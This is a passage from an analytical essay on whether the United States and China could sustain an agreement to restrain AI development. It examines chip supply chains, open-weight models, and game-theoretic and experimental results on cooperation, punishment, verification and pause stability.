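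China depends on these suppliers too. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

The four countries could undermine an agreement by selling chips or machines to states outside it, or they could help enforce it. There is some evidence that their companies would cooperate. After Washington tightened its export rules in November 2026, TSMC and Samsung began to pause some shipments to Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. But TSMC and Samsung were responding to an American rule, so this is weak evidence of what the governments of Taiwan and South Korea would do if they disagreed with Washington.

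It's also unclear how much control these governments have. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) distinguishes between what a country's firms do and what happens on its territory. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese firms are linked to one position, while activity in Vietnam is linked to four. Neither kind of link is enough to show that the government is in control.

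### Whether each government can commit its firms

A count of two players treats each country as a single player. But in the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete, and Epoch AI counts six leading AI companies in China. If neither government could bind its firms, there would be about eleven players, far too many for full cooperation in the coalition model.

The White House accord that President Trump and six American technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so a company could break it without legal penalty.

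Washington has stronger powers over exports. The November 2026 rule requires a license to supply chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. It does not cover data centers in the United States, even if the customer is Chinese, and does not limit what American companies train at home. A cap on domestic training would probably require an act of Congress.

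Even on exports, the American government is not a single actor. ChinaTalk reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the new rule, while critics accused the Commerce Secretary of stalling a crackdown on chip diversion. A week later, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over diversion and espionage. ChinaTalk now doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. A Chinese negotiator would have reason to ask which part of the government made a promise and whether the rest would keep it.

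If Congress did pass a cap, a few companies would account for most of the capacity. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But ownership is only a rough guide to who trains frontier models. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories, and a cloud company can rent chips to anybody. Regulators would have to monitor how the chips were used as well as who owned them.

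Beijing has required companies to register public generative AI services since 2023, so it can keep a model off the Chinese market. It could probably also order a company to stop a training run in a Chinese data center, and China has no independent legislature or courts that might block the order. Its power is weaker abroad. Beijing can give orders to a Chinese company that rents chips in Johor, but it has no authority over the data center itself. Washington can cut off the data center's supply of chips but can't give orders to the company. A joint limit on such data centers would be easier to enforce than one that either government imposed alone.

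### Models that anyone can download

Several of China's leading developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can then download and run the models without the developer's permission. Alibaba publishes some models but offers others, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through an online service. American companies also release open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4, but keep their best models closed. A ban on open release would affect both countries, but Chinese developers would have to change more.

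Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or similar ones, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the truth.

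Open weights let a country use better models than it can make. When Mistral Medium 3 came out in May 2025, a French company could already download DeepSeek-R1, which scored about four points higher. A country's users are therefore not as far behind the frontier as its developers are. Any government can get within about ten months of the frontier without training a model, as long as companies elsewhere keep releasing their weights.

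Barnett classifies the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Governments can't recall copies of a model that has already been published, even if they stop their companies from publishing more.

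### How many players each kind of agreement has

A pause at the frontier has two players at first, provided each government can bind its own firms. Only the United States and China have several developers near the lead, and neither has much reason to pause if the other refuses. France is the most likely third player, judging by Mistral's score in 2025, and more countries could follow during a long pause.

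A cap on computing power would involve more than two players, and the lower the cap, the more there would be. *An International Agreement* proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. About a thousand H100s could do that much in twelve days, so many countries would be able to break the limit. The proposal would also require any group of more than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a monitored facility. Under those terms, nearly every country with a modern economy would have to cooperate.

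A cap aimed only at the largest training runs would involve fewer countries. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, which would require about 58,000 H100s running for a hundred days. About seven countries matter most for such a cap: the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan, and hosts of large foreign data centers such as Malaysia. The effective number is smaller if Washington can get the chip-making countries to cooperate.

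The number of countries needed for an agreement to limit misuse depends on whether the model is already public. Two or three governments could keep the most dangerous future models closed, since only their companies are likely to build them. But for models that anyone can already download, such as Kimi K2.6, every country where somebody might run a copy would have to police its own users.

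## How the number of players matters when the game is repeated

In the coalition model, two or three countries cooperate fully and a hundred achieve almost nothing, but the countries choose only once. The third premise of the case for a two-power exception is that two players who meet repeatedly can sustain deep restraint, because each can threaten to punish the other in later rounds. A hundred countries could make the same threat, and it might help them just as much.

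### How deep patient countries can go

The payoff is still Q − q²/2, and N countries play repeatedly. Each promises x units of restraint per round. As in the two-player game, they all follow the grim strategy, which means they keep their promises until any country breaks its promise, then go back to 1 unit each per round forever.

A country that cheats does best by dropping to 1 unit while the others still deliver x. Compared with keeping its promise, it

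- gains (x − 1)²/2 in the round in which it cheats
- loses (x − 1)(N − (x + 1)/2) in every later round.

With a discount factor of d, losing the same amount in every later round is as bad as losing d/(1 − d) times that amount now. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

(x − 1)²/2 ≤ (d/(1 − d)) × (x − 1)(N − (x + 1)/2)

which simplifies to

x ≤ 1 + 2d(N − 1)

The jointly best level is x = N, so the countries can sustain full cooperation whenever d is at least 1/2. N cancels out, so the patience required is the same for any number of countries.

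Less patient countries can still sustain part of the best level. The table follows from the formula.

| Discount factor | Restraint per country, two countries (best is 2) | Restraint per country, a hundred countries (best is 100) | Share of possible gain, any number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 20.8 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 50.5 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 80.2 | 96% |
| 0.5 or more | 2 | 100 | 100% |

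When a hundred countries play only once, the deepest treaty that all of them will stay in achieves about 5 percent of the possible gain. Repeating the game raises this to 36 percent, even if the countries value the next round only a tenth as much as the present one.

More members don't increase the temptation to cheat. A cheater saves the cost of its own restraint and gives up its own benefit from it, and neither amount depends on how many other countries there are. But each extra country adds to what the cheater loses when the agreement collapses, so a larger group needs less patience to sustain the same depth. Two countries need a discount factor of 0.5 to sustain 2 units each, while a hundred need only about 0.005.

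On this calculation, having only two players is no advantage. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, objects to results of this kind because a game repeated forever can't explain why countries sometimes fail to cooperate, just as a game played once can't explain why they ever do.

### Threats that the punishers would take back

The grim strategy's threat is weak because carrying it out hurts every country. If a hundred countries have each promised 100 units and one cheats, the strategy requires each of them to accept 99.5 points a round forever instead of 5,000. Once the cheating is over, every country, including the cheater, would be better off if they all forgave it and started again. A country that foresees this has little reason to fear being punished for cheating.

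Barrett therefore requires an agreement to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the countries that have to punish a cheater would still want to when the time came. He tests this in a simpler game, in which each country either cooperates or doesn't. Each country that cooperates gives b points to every country, itself included, and loses c points. No country would cooperate alone, because c is larger than b, but all N countries do better if they all cooperate, because Nb is larger than c. Barrett's general version also lets cooperation become more valuable to countries that cooperate themselves, but the plain version is enough here.

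With two countries, b = 2 and c = 3, this is the same game as the AI table at the start.

Barrett replaces the grim strategy with one called Getting-Even, in which a country cooperates unless it has cheated less often than another country has. A country that cheats must then cooperate for the same number of rounds while the others don't, after which everyone cooperates again. Barrett prefers this to tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move, because a single lapse can leave two tit-for-tat players taking turns to cheat forever.

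During the punishment, each punisher gets b points, all of them from the offender's cooperation. If the punishers forgave the offender and went back to full cooperation, each would get Nb − c. They prefer to punish only if b is at least as large as Nb − c, which means

N ≤ c/b + 1

Because c is larger than b, the limit on the right-hand side is always above 2. Two countries therefore always meet the condition, but three may not. With b = 2 and c = 3, for example, the limit is 2.5. If there were three countries, each of the two punishers would get 2 points from punishing and 3 from forgiving, so they would forgive.

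Under this condition, a large group can sustain full cooperation only if each member's net gain from the agreement is no more than its benefit from one country's cooperation. In one of Barrett's examples, b = 1 and c = 149, and 150 countries can cooperate fully, but each gives up 149 points to get 150. In another, b = 3 and c = 4, and only two countries can cooperate fully, although three would gain 5 points each if they could.

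Restraint on AI is worth most when the shared danger is large compared with the cost of slowing down. Then c/b is close to 1, and the limit is just above two. This is the best theoretical argument that a US-China agreement could work where one with more members would fail.

### How much patience two countries need

Getting-Even has to deter cheating as well as appeal to the punisher. With b = 2 and c = 3, a country that cheats gains 1 point now (2 instead of 1) and loses 2 in the next round (−1 instead of 1), when it makes amends. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if d is at least 1/2.

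The cheater must also be willing to accept its punishment. If it refuses, both countries race and get 0, and it still has to accept the punishment before cooperation can resume. Accepting is again better if d is at least 1/2, the same threshold as under the grim strategy. Two countries can therefore drop the threat to race forever without needing more patience.

The punishment is awkward when applied to AI, though. A government that secretly trained a model above the limit would then have to keep to the limit while its rival openly exceeded it. The rival would get 2 points instead of the usual 1, which makes the threat credible but also gives each government a reason to accuse the other falsely and claim a round of racing as compensation. This problem doesn't arise in Barrett's model, because countries can see what the others have done, but it could easily arise between two governments that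 keep inspectors out of their military data centers.

### Letting a few countries punish

Barrett's test also sets a strict limit in the coalition model, where countries can choose any level of restraint. Suppose one of N countries cheats on full cooperation and then makes amends, while all the others drop to 1 unit for a round. Each punisher's payoff from punishing minus its payoff from forgiving is −(N − 1)(N − 3)/2. With k in place of N, the same expression gives a country's gain from staying in a coalition when the game is played once. The limit is three countries in both cases, so on this test repetition doesn't raise it.

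The limit depends on who must agree to forgive. Barrett considers having only some countries punish, but rejects this because the others, who keep cooperating, lose from the punishment and would rather forgive. Perhaps the countries that gain from the punishment could block forgiveness, though.

Suppose the players are the United States, China and France, with b = 2 and c = 3, so each gets 3 points when all hold back. France races for one round and gains 1 point. In the next round France holds back and only the United States races, which gives the United States 4 points and leaves France and China with 1 each. China would rather forgive France and get 3 points, but the United States prefers to race and get 4. France loses 2 points in that round, so cheating doesn't benefit it if d is at least 1/2. With these values of b and c, one punisher is enough to deter cheating for any number of countries.

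Under a weaker definition, an agreement is renegotiation-proof if there is never a time when every country would rather drop the punishment. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009) uses this definition and lets countries choose any level of emissions. It finds that an efficient agreement among all countries is always possible if the discount factor is high enough, and concludes that governments don't have to choose between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow".

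In the coalition model, punishers who drop to 1 unit still prefer punishing to forgiving as long as they make up no more than (N + 1)/2 of the N countries. If the offender makes amends for one round at the level it originally promised, full cooperation requires at least the following level of patience.

| Countries | Most countries that would willingly punish | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
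| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.99 |

A larger group needs more patience to sustain cooperation. A discount factor of 0.99 is plausible for a government that faces an interest rate of 1 percent a round and is certain that the race will continue. If there is a 5 percent chance that the race ends before the next round, the factor falls to about 0.94, which is too low for a hundred countries but more than enough for two.

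A better-designed punishment could reduce this requirement. *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game* (Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou, 2011) proposes a rule called Linear Compensation that keeps the group's total effort constant. A country that falls short has to do more in the next round, and the others do correspondingly less. If two countries owe 2 units each and one delivers only 1, then with a penalty factor of 1.2 that country owes 2.6 units in the next round and the other owes 1.4. Since the total stays at its best level, no new deal could make everybody better off, so the countries have no shared reason to renegotiate. The paper proves that this works for any number of players.

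The proof assumes conditions that AI restraint may not meet. After each round, everybody must know what every country contributed, and there must be no limit on how much extra an offender can owe. Costs must also be shared as they would be in a market for emission permits, so that one more unit costs every country the same. Tradable chip quotas might come close to meeting these conditions. A single cap on training runs would not, because a country can't make up for one oversized run with extra contributions.

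*Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) models cooperation without punishment. Any member can end the current agreement and reopen talks, and nobody knows which countries will sign the next one. Patient countries can reach a large, lasting agreement after a series of small, short-lived ones, though only if they think success is possible but unlikely to come soon. If they are too confident, members leave a good agreement in the hope of benefiting from the next one without joining it. The model has at least four countries. With only two, a country that ends the agreement can't benefit from another as an outsider, because the other country can't form one alone.

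These models give different answers on whether large groups can cooperate, and they make different assumptions about how patient governments are, whose consent forgiveness requires and how well countries can observe each other. Two countries need a discount factor of only 1/2 to cooperate under every rule tested here, and there are no bystanders whose consent might be required. Having only two players helps cooperation, but by less than when the game is played once.

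### Two, three and four sellers in the laboratory

Experiments can show whether small groups cooperate more. Many use a market game in which each participant plays a firm and decides how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises, so the firms earn most if they all hold back, but each is tempted to produce more. Economists call holding back collusion. It harms customers, but among the players it is equivalent to restraint.

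*Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reports one of the best-known experiments of this kind, in which pairs of sellers colluded more than groups of four. Most later experiments had similar results. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2021) reviews them and cites Horstmann and colleagues, who pooled earlier studies and found more collusion with two sellers than with three or four.

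Oechssler, Roomets and Roth tested whether larger groups just need more time to learn to collude. An earlier study had found that sellers compete hard for the first 25 to 50 rounds but learn to collude over 1,200 rounds. In the repeat experiment, pairs of sellers also learned to collude, but no market with four sellers became permanently collusive. Average output in the four-seller markets always stayed above the level that self-interested firms would choose in a single round.

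Two players eventually cooperated, but the US and China don't have 1,200 rounds. If a round is a generation of AI models or a yearly budget, 25 rounds might cover the whole period in which an agreement matters, and players in the earlier study were still competing at that point.

None of this shows that the number of sellers is the cause, because adding sellers to the usual version of the market game also changes the payoffs. Hanaki and Masiliūnas divide what a seller gains each round from collusion by what it could gain by cheating once. This ratio is 0.89 with two sellers and 0.64 with four. If the game went on forever, sustaining collusion would require a discount factor of about 0.53 with two sellers and about 0.61 with four.

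To separate the two effects, Hanaki and Masiliūnas ran a second version in which a firm's profit depended on the others' average output instead of their total. The ratio was then 0.64 whether there were two, three or four firms. Altogether, 360 participants played in 129 markets, each with the same players for 20 rounds. Participants had 30 seconds for each decision, and a table or calculator showed them what each choice would earn.

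In the usual version, two sellers colluded more than four did, which is the typical result. When two and four sellers faced the same incentives, the number of sellers had no effect on average output or profit. Isaac and Walker found the same pattern in an older experiment, which Hanaki and Masiliūnas also describe, where people contributed to a common fund. People gave less in groups of ten than in groups of four, but the difference disappeared when each contribution was worth as much to every member in both group sizes.

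This fits the grim-strategy formula, in which the number of countries doesn't matter as long as each one's incentives stay the same. In AI, an additional power would probably change the others' incentives. If the first country to develop the technology wins one large prize, two countries that both hold back can each expect about half of it, while five can each expect a fifth. In both cases, a country that races while the others hold back could win nearly all of it. The AI race therefore looks more like the ordinary market game, in which cooperation is easier to sustain between two players.

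Hanaki and Masiliūnas also found that markets with fewer sellers varied more from one another. Pairs chose both collusive and very competitive outputs more often than larger groups did. So having two players doesn't make restraint the likely outcome in a single case such as the US-China relationship.

Such experiments usually use students playing for small sums. The experiments can show how people respond to incentives they understand, and whether a theory's predictions fail even under ideal conditions, but not how patient a government is or how it behaves when national survival is at stake. The review by Hanaki and Masiliūnas includes one study with managers as well as students, in which the difference between two and three sellers wasn't statistically significant among the managers. That is a small reason to doubt that the effect carries over to experienced decision-makers.

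Another difference is that governments negotiate openly, whereas two of the studies in the review report the effect specifically for sellers who couldn't talk to each other. If talking helps larger groups more than pairs, these experiments overstate the advantage of having two players.

It is also unclear from experiments whether threats have to be credible. In 2011, Heitzig and colleagues considered the evidence scarce and inconclusive, citing one study that found credible threats necessary but not sufficient for cooperation, and another in which people sometimes cooperated without them.

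### If the game is not a prisoner's dilemma

All of this assumes that each government prefers to race no matter what the other does. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could instead be in each state's interest, even without punishment.

The two states in the model choose only once, and one of them eventually wins. A safe win is worth 1 point. The outcome then depends on four quantities.

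- The capability gap determines how likely the leader is to win if both make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing.
- Uncertainty determines how much racing improves a state's chance of winning.
- The cost of losing control of the system, C, falls on both states and can be greater than 1.

A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, and a winner that paused has none. The 15 percent comes from surveys of AI researchers, which are very uncertain according to the paper.

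Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale). If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82 percent. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for C.

- Below about 1.6, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to pause if the other does and race if the other does.
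- Above about 8.9, each state prefers to pause even if the other races.

The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. With a winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances.

A large gap between the two states creates a different problem. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, once C is above about 1.4, but the trailing state keeps racing until C is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the trailing state tries to overtake it. The paper calls this world "Subversion". In this model, if the United States has a large lead, the hard part of a deal is persuading China.

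If losing control could mean human extinction, a value of C above 8.9 seems reasonable, and the prisoner's dilemma would be too pessimistic. But the model may make pausing look more attractive than it is. Two states that both pause have the same chances of winning as two that both race, and they avoid the 15 percent risk, so both always prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. A government that expects to lose years of economic growth or medical progress by pausing might not. The model's assumptions rule out a deadlock, in which both states would rather race.

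The model also uses one value of C for both states. If two equally capable states had different values, say 10 and 1, the first would pause and the second would race. The outcome therefore depends on each government's own belief about C, and the paper's evidence of those beliefs is indirect. It cites opinion polls, open letters by researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that followed. These show that concern has grown, but not that any government thinks losing control is several times as bad as winning is good.

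The size of C also affects how much it helps to have only two players. If C is large enough that each state would pause alone, a hundred states would pause as readily as two. Barrett describes the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals this way, since the benefits were so large that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one.

In the middle range, each additional country is one more that might race. If a government is 90 percent sure that each of the other countries won't race, and these chances are independent, it can be 90 percent confident in a two-country pause but only 39 percent confident in a pause among ten. Roussel and colleagues also expect that more players would make a stable moratorium less likely, though they haven't modeled this.

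If C is below the first threshold, restraint again depends on punishment in later rounds, but this model has no later rounds because the race stops when one state wins.

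## How deep restraint can go when one side might win the race

An AI race, unlike a contest over emissions, could end with one side so far ahead that the other can no longer respond. That possibility weakens the threat of punishment that sustains repeated cooperation and gives each side more to gain from breaking the agreement.

### A future that might not come

Suppose each government needs six months to notice that the other has cheated and respond, so one round lasts six months. If each government discounts the future by 5 percent a year, a payoff six months away is worth about 0.98 of the same payoff today. If there is also an even chance that one side wins decisively in any six months, the next round has only a 50 percent chance of happening, and the discount factor falls to 0.98 × 0.5, or about 0.49.

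That is just below the 0.5 that two countries need in a prisoner's dilemma where each side either races or holds back. Both sides therefore cheat, and the agreement achieves nothing.

The outcome is very different if countries can choose any level of restraint. In the coalition model, two countries with a discount factor of d can each sustain 1 + 2d units of restraint, so a discount factor of 0.49 still allows 1.98 of the ideal 2 units.

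| Chance that the race ends within six months | Discount factor | Restraint per country (best is 2) | Share of possible gain | All-or-nothing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 2 | 100% | holds |
| 25% | 0.73 | 2 | 100% | holds |
| 50% | 0.49 | 1.98 | 99.9% | collapses |
| 75% | 0.24 | 1.49 | 74% | collapses |
| 90% | 0.10 | 1.20 | 35% | collapses |

The two models differ because small promises are much easier to keep than large ones. If each country promises 1.1 units instead of the 1 it would choose anyway, a cheater gains 0.005 points and loses 0.095 points in every later round. If each promises 2 units, a cheater gains 0.5 points and loses 0.5 points in every later round. Two countries that can't sustain the full amount can therefore promise a little less, until neither gains by cheating. If they can only choose full restraint or none, a discount factor just below the threshold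 rules out any agreement.

Faster detection helps a lot. With the same 50% chance of a decisive win every six months, the discount factor per round is about 0.89 for a government that can respond within one month and about 0.24 for one that needs a year. The all-or-nothing agreement holds if the response takes less than about 5.8 months.

Governments can set a cap on training runs at any level, so those that can't sustain a complete pause could agree on a cap somewhat above the safest level. This works only if exceeding the cap by a little brings only a small advantage. If AI abilities arrive in jumps, one slightly larger training run might be enough to win the race.

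The 0.49 figure may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes the race can end even while both sides keep their promises. If only racing can produce a decisive win, two countries that both hold back have a discount factor of about 0.98. But a cheater might then win the race outright, and a discount factor doesn't include the value of that win.

### What the first defector stands to gain

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what a chip has done or block certain uses of it. They also model the prize for winning the race. In their model, two powers have an agreement about AI, and each decides whether to secretly break it. Once the other side finds out, it races too.

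Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. Three other quantities matter:

- W is the value of winning the race.
- c is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- p is the chance that whoever defects first goes on to win, if there is no catastrophe.

The agreement is stable if W × (1 − c) × p is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie consider W = 1.5 and c = 0.1 reasonable. With those values, a state would defect only if its chance of winning, p, were at least 74 percent. They think chips that report violations quickly could keep p well below that.

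Aarne and Petrie start their estimate of c from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise the figure because they are interested in a world without coordination, and because a race could also cause a great-power war.

The estimate of W is less well supported, and it matters more. By the paper's estimate, a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would have a W between 2 and 10. The value of 1.5 is a compromise between that range and the lower W of a state that cares little about gaining more than it already has. If c is 0.1 and W is above about 2.2, a state would rather race with even odds of winning than keep the agreement, so even instant detection wouldn't make the agreement stable.

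Aarne and Petrie claim that nobody would defect, whatever their odds of winning, if c is above 1/W. The stability condition actually gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W, which is 33 percent instead of 67 percent when W is 1.5, so agreements look more stable than the paper suggests. However, the paper also assumes that losing is as bad as a catastrophe, which, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, overstates stability if losing is less bad. If losing were worth 0.25 instead of 0, a state with W = 1.5 and c = 0.1 would defect at odds of 69 percent instead of 74.

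A state that is already ahead might not join at all. With the same values of W and c, a leader that thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning gets 1.08 from racing and 1 from the agreement. It would join if it thought the chance of catastrophe was at least 17 percent, or if the other side offered large enough concessions.

The type of agreement affects how much the first defector gains. Aarne and Petrie compare two types:

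- In a verification agreement, the chips report what they have been used for but don't block anything. A state that detects cheating can put all its chips to unrestricted use at once, so p stays close to 0.5.
- In a ruleset agreement, the chips refuse forbidden work. This makes cheating harder, but a state that finds a way around the block can race while its rival's chips still obey the rules, so p could be much higher.

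Aarne and Petrie don't attach numbers to this comparison. With W = 1.5 and c = 0.1, a verification agreement with p = 0.5 is comfortably stable, because defecting is worth only 0.68. If p were 0.8 under a ruleset agreement, defecting would be worth 1.08 and the agreement would fail. The size of p depends on the weakness the cheater finds. Tampering with chips by hand is slow, but a software flaw might free many at once.

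Updating the rules gives states another way to cheat. Aarne and Petrie suggest that every major state should have to approve each new set of rules, and that chips should lock down if their current rules expire. A state that had secretly freed its own chips could then shut down its rival's chips by refusing to sign an update. Letting any single state extend the old rules would prevent this, but a state could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly keep the looser ones running in some of its data centers.

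Verification agreements have a different weakness. Both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement fails, they can start a very fast race immediately. The prospect of a more dangerous race gives each side another reason not to defect, but the result is worse if one defects anyway. For a US-China agreement, verification looks better if the main worry is a secret breakout, and a ruleset looks better if the main worry is that talks will collapse and both sides will race openly.

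### Pacing AI to safety research

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. The advantage a developer gains by cheating depends on how long it can hide its progress.

The two developers share a risk of disaster only while the leader's capability exceeds the safety level this research has reached. A developer's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, so the shared risk is the only reason to slow down.

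If the disaster risk above the safety level is a constant rate h, there are three regions.

| Disaster risk | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| h between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| h above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing by both at all times |

The lower limit comes from comparing two developers who both slow to the speed of safety research with two who both race. When both slow, each gives up the profits from its own progress (α) but avoids the losses from its rival's progress (β). The upper limit applies to a developer whose rival races regardless. That developer gives up the same profits by slowing but still suffers the losses, so the danger has to be greater before slowing is worthwhile.

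Developers can pace AI without always moving at the speed of safety research. The one behind races to catch up, while the leader waits or races a little further before waiting. Two tied developers wait for safety research if they are slightly ahead of it, but keep racing if they are too far ahead, because waiting would mean too much lost profit and exposure to the risk. An agreement to pace AI is therefore easier to reach before capabilities get far ahead of safety.

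In the middle region, a threat to race forever after any violation can sustain pacing, and the threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium. When the danger is low, threats don't help. If the developers also discount the future heavily enough and start tied at the safety level, they race forever in every equilibrium.

If two governments are competing for supremacy, a rival's progress hurts each of them almost as much as its own progress helps, so β is close to α. Racing together then gains them very little, so the lower limit is close to zero and even a small shared danger makes pacing possible. But the upper limit doesn't change, so racing also remains possible across almost the whole range below it. Fierce rivals could either pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

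All this assumes that each developer sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time before its developer deploys it. A cheater can race during this time while its rival still paces, and keeps the resulting lead even if the rival races as soon as it finds out.

- If the danger is low, pacing is impossible with any lag.
- If the danger is in the middle region, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough.
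- If the danger is high, pacing is possible with any lag.

The paper's formula gives the longest lag that still allows pacing. If disaster risk is constant and g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and the discount rate is 3, values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the middle region runs from 0.5 to 1. One unit of time is how long a racing developer needs to gain one unit of capability.

| Disaster risk | Longest lag that allows pacing | How much a cheater could raise its profits before its rival sees anything |
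|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 1 or more | any | any amount |

Near the bottom of the middle region, almost any secrecy destroys the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could gain from committing to reveal their progress before deployment, for example to outside evaluators working inside the company. Two states might gain in the same way from allowing inspectors into their government laboratories.

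Fudenberg and Koh model firms, and they suggest only in a footnote that their results might apply to the United States and China. A government would lose far more than profits in a disaster, which should make pacing easier. But nobody can win in the model. A firm that falls behind still earns profits, though smaller ones, while a state that falls behind might lose its ability to respond. So the lags in the table are probably too generous for two states that fear a decisive defeat.

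### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan's model includes that fear, and it measures how much time a country has to respond to a secret advance. It has a leader and a follower that trails by six months. The follower progresses through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share δ of the capability gap G each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

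T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. Learning from the leader is fast while the gap is wide and slows as it closes, so the follower needs more than six months to catch up. If it takes twelve, the formula implies that about 80 percent of the follower's progress came from the leader before the halt. On its own research alone, it would need about thirty months.

A fuller version of the model, in which better AI speeds up research, gives a share of 81 percent. Gan took the six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't measurements of China.

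The leader could therefore pause alone for up to twelve months without being overtaken. In this scenario, that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent. If both countries pause for twelve months, the chance is 27 percent. An agreement helps mainly by making a longer pause possible, and a joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7 percent. This assumes that the first country to develop AI better than any human expert can also end the danger from the other's program. If it can't, the chance of catastrophe after the 24-month pause is 79 percent.

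The response window shrinks during a joint pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles research capacity every year. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but a follower that started a secret program 24 months in would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12.

Each government then faces four possible payoffs.

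| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| The country advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The country waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first number in each calculation is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Full strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally if both pause or both race. The last number is the cost of developing AI (0.8) or of pausing (0.2).

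Gan chose all these values for illustration rather than estimating them. Nothing is known about how much either government values survival or control in these units. The dates that follow from the payoffs show how the model works and are not forecasts.

The pause has to pass two tests.

If a cheater is caught within the response window, its rival resumes development and both get 1.0. If it isn't caught in time, it gets 3.2. A joint pause gives each side 2.5, so cheating is no better than pausing if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. If monitoring finds a secret program at an average rate of m times a month, m must be at least 0.383 divided by the window in months, or 0.032 for a twelve-month window.

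Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. The joint pause is otherwise worth 1.5 points more than a race, so neither country will join if m is above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

The two limits meet when the response window is 6.89 months. With any shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause, and after that the two countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. At month 24, the pause would still be worth 2.5 points, but monitoring would cost 1.8, leaving each country with 0.7.

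The threat to resume development is credible in this example because racing is worth 1.0 to the leader and waiting is worth 0.6. If the race is much more dangerous, the threat is no longer credible. Gan uses the scenario's own risks, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, and finds that the leader would at first rather let the follower advance than race, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough for the threat to be credible, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

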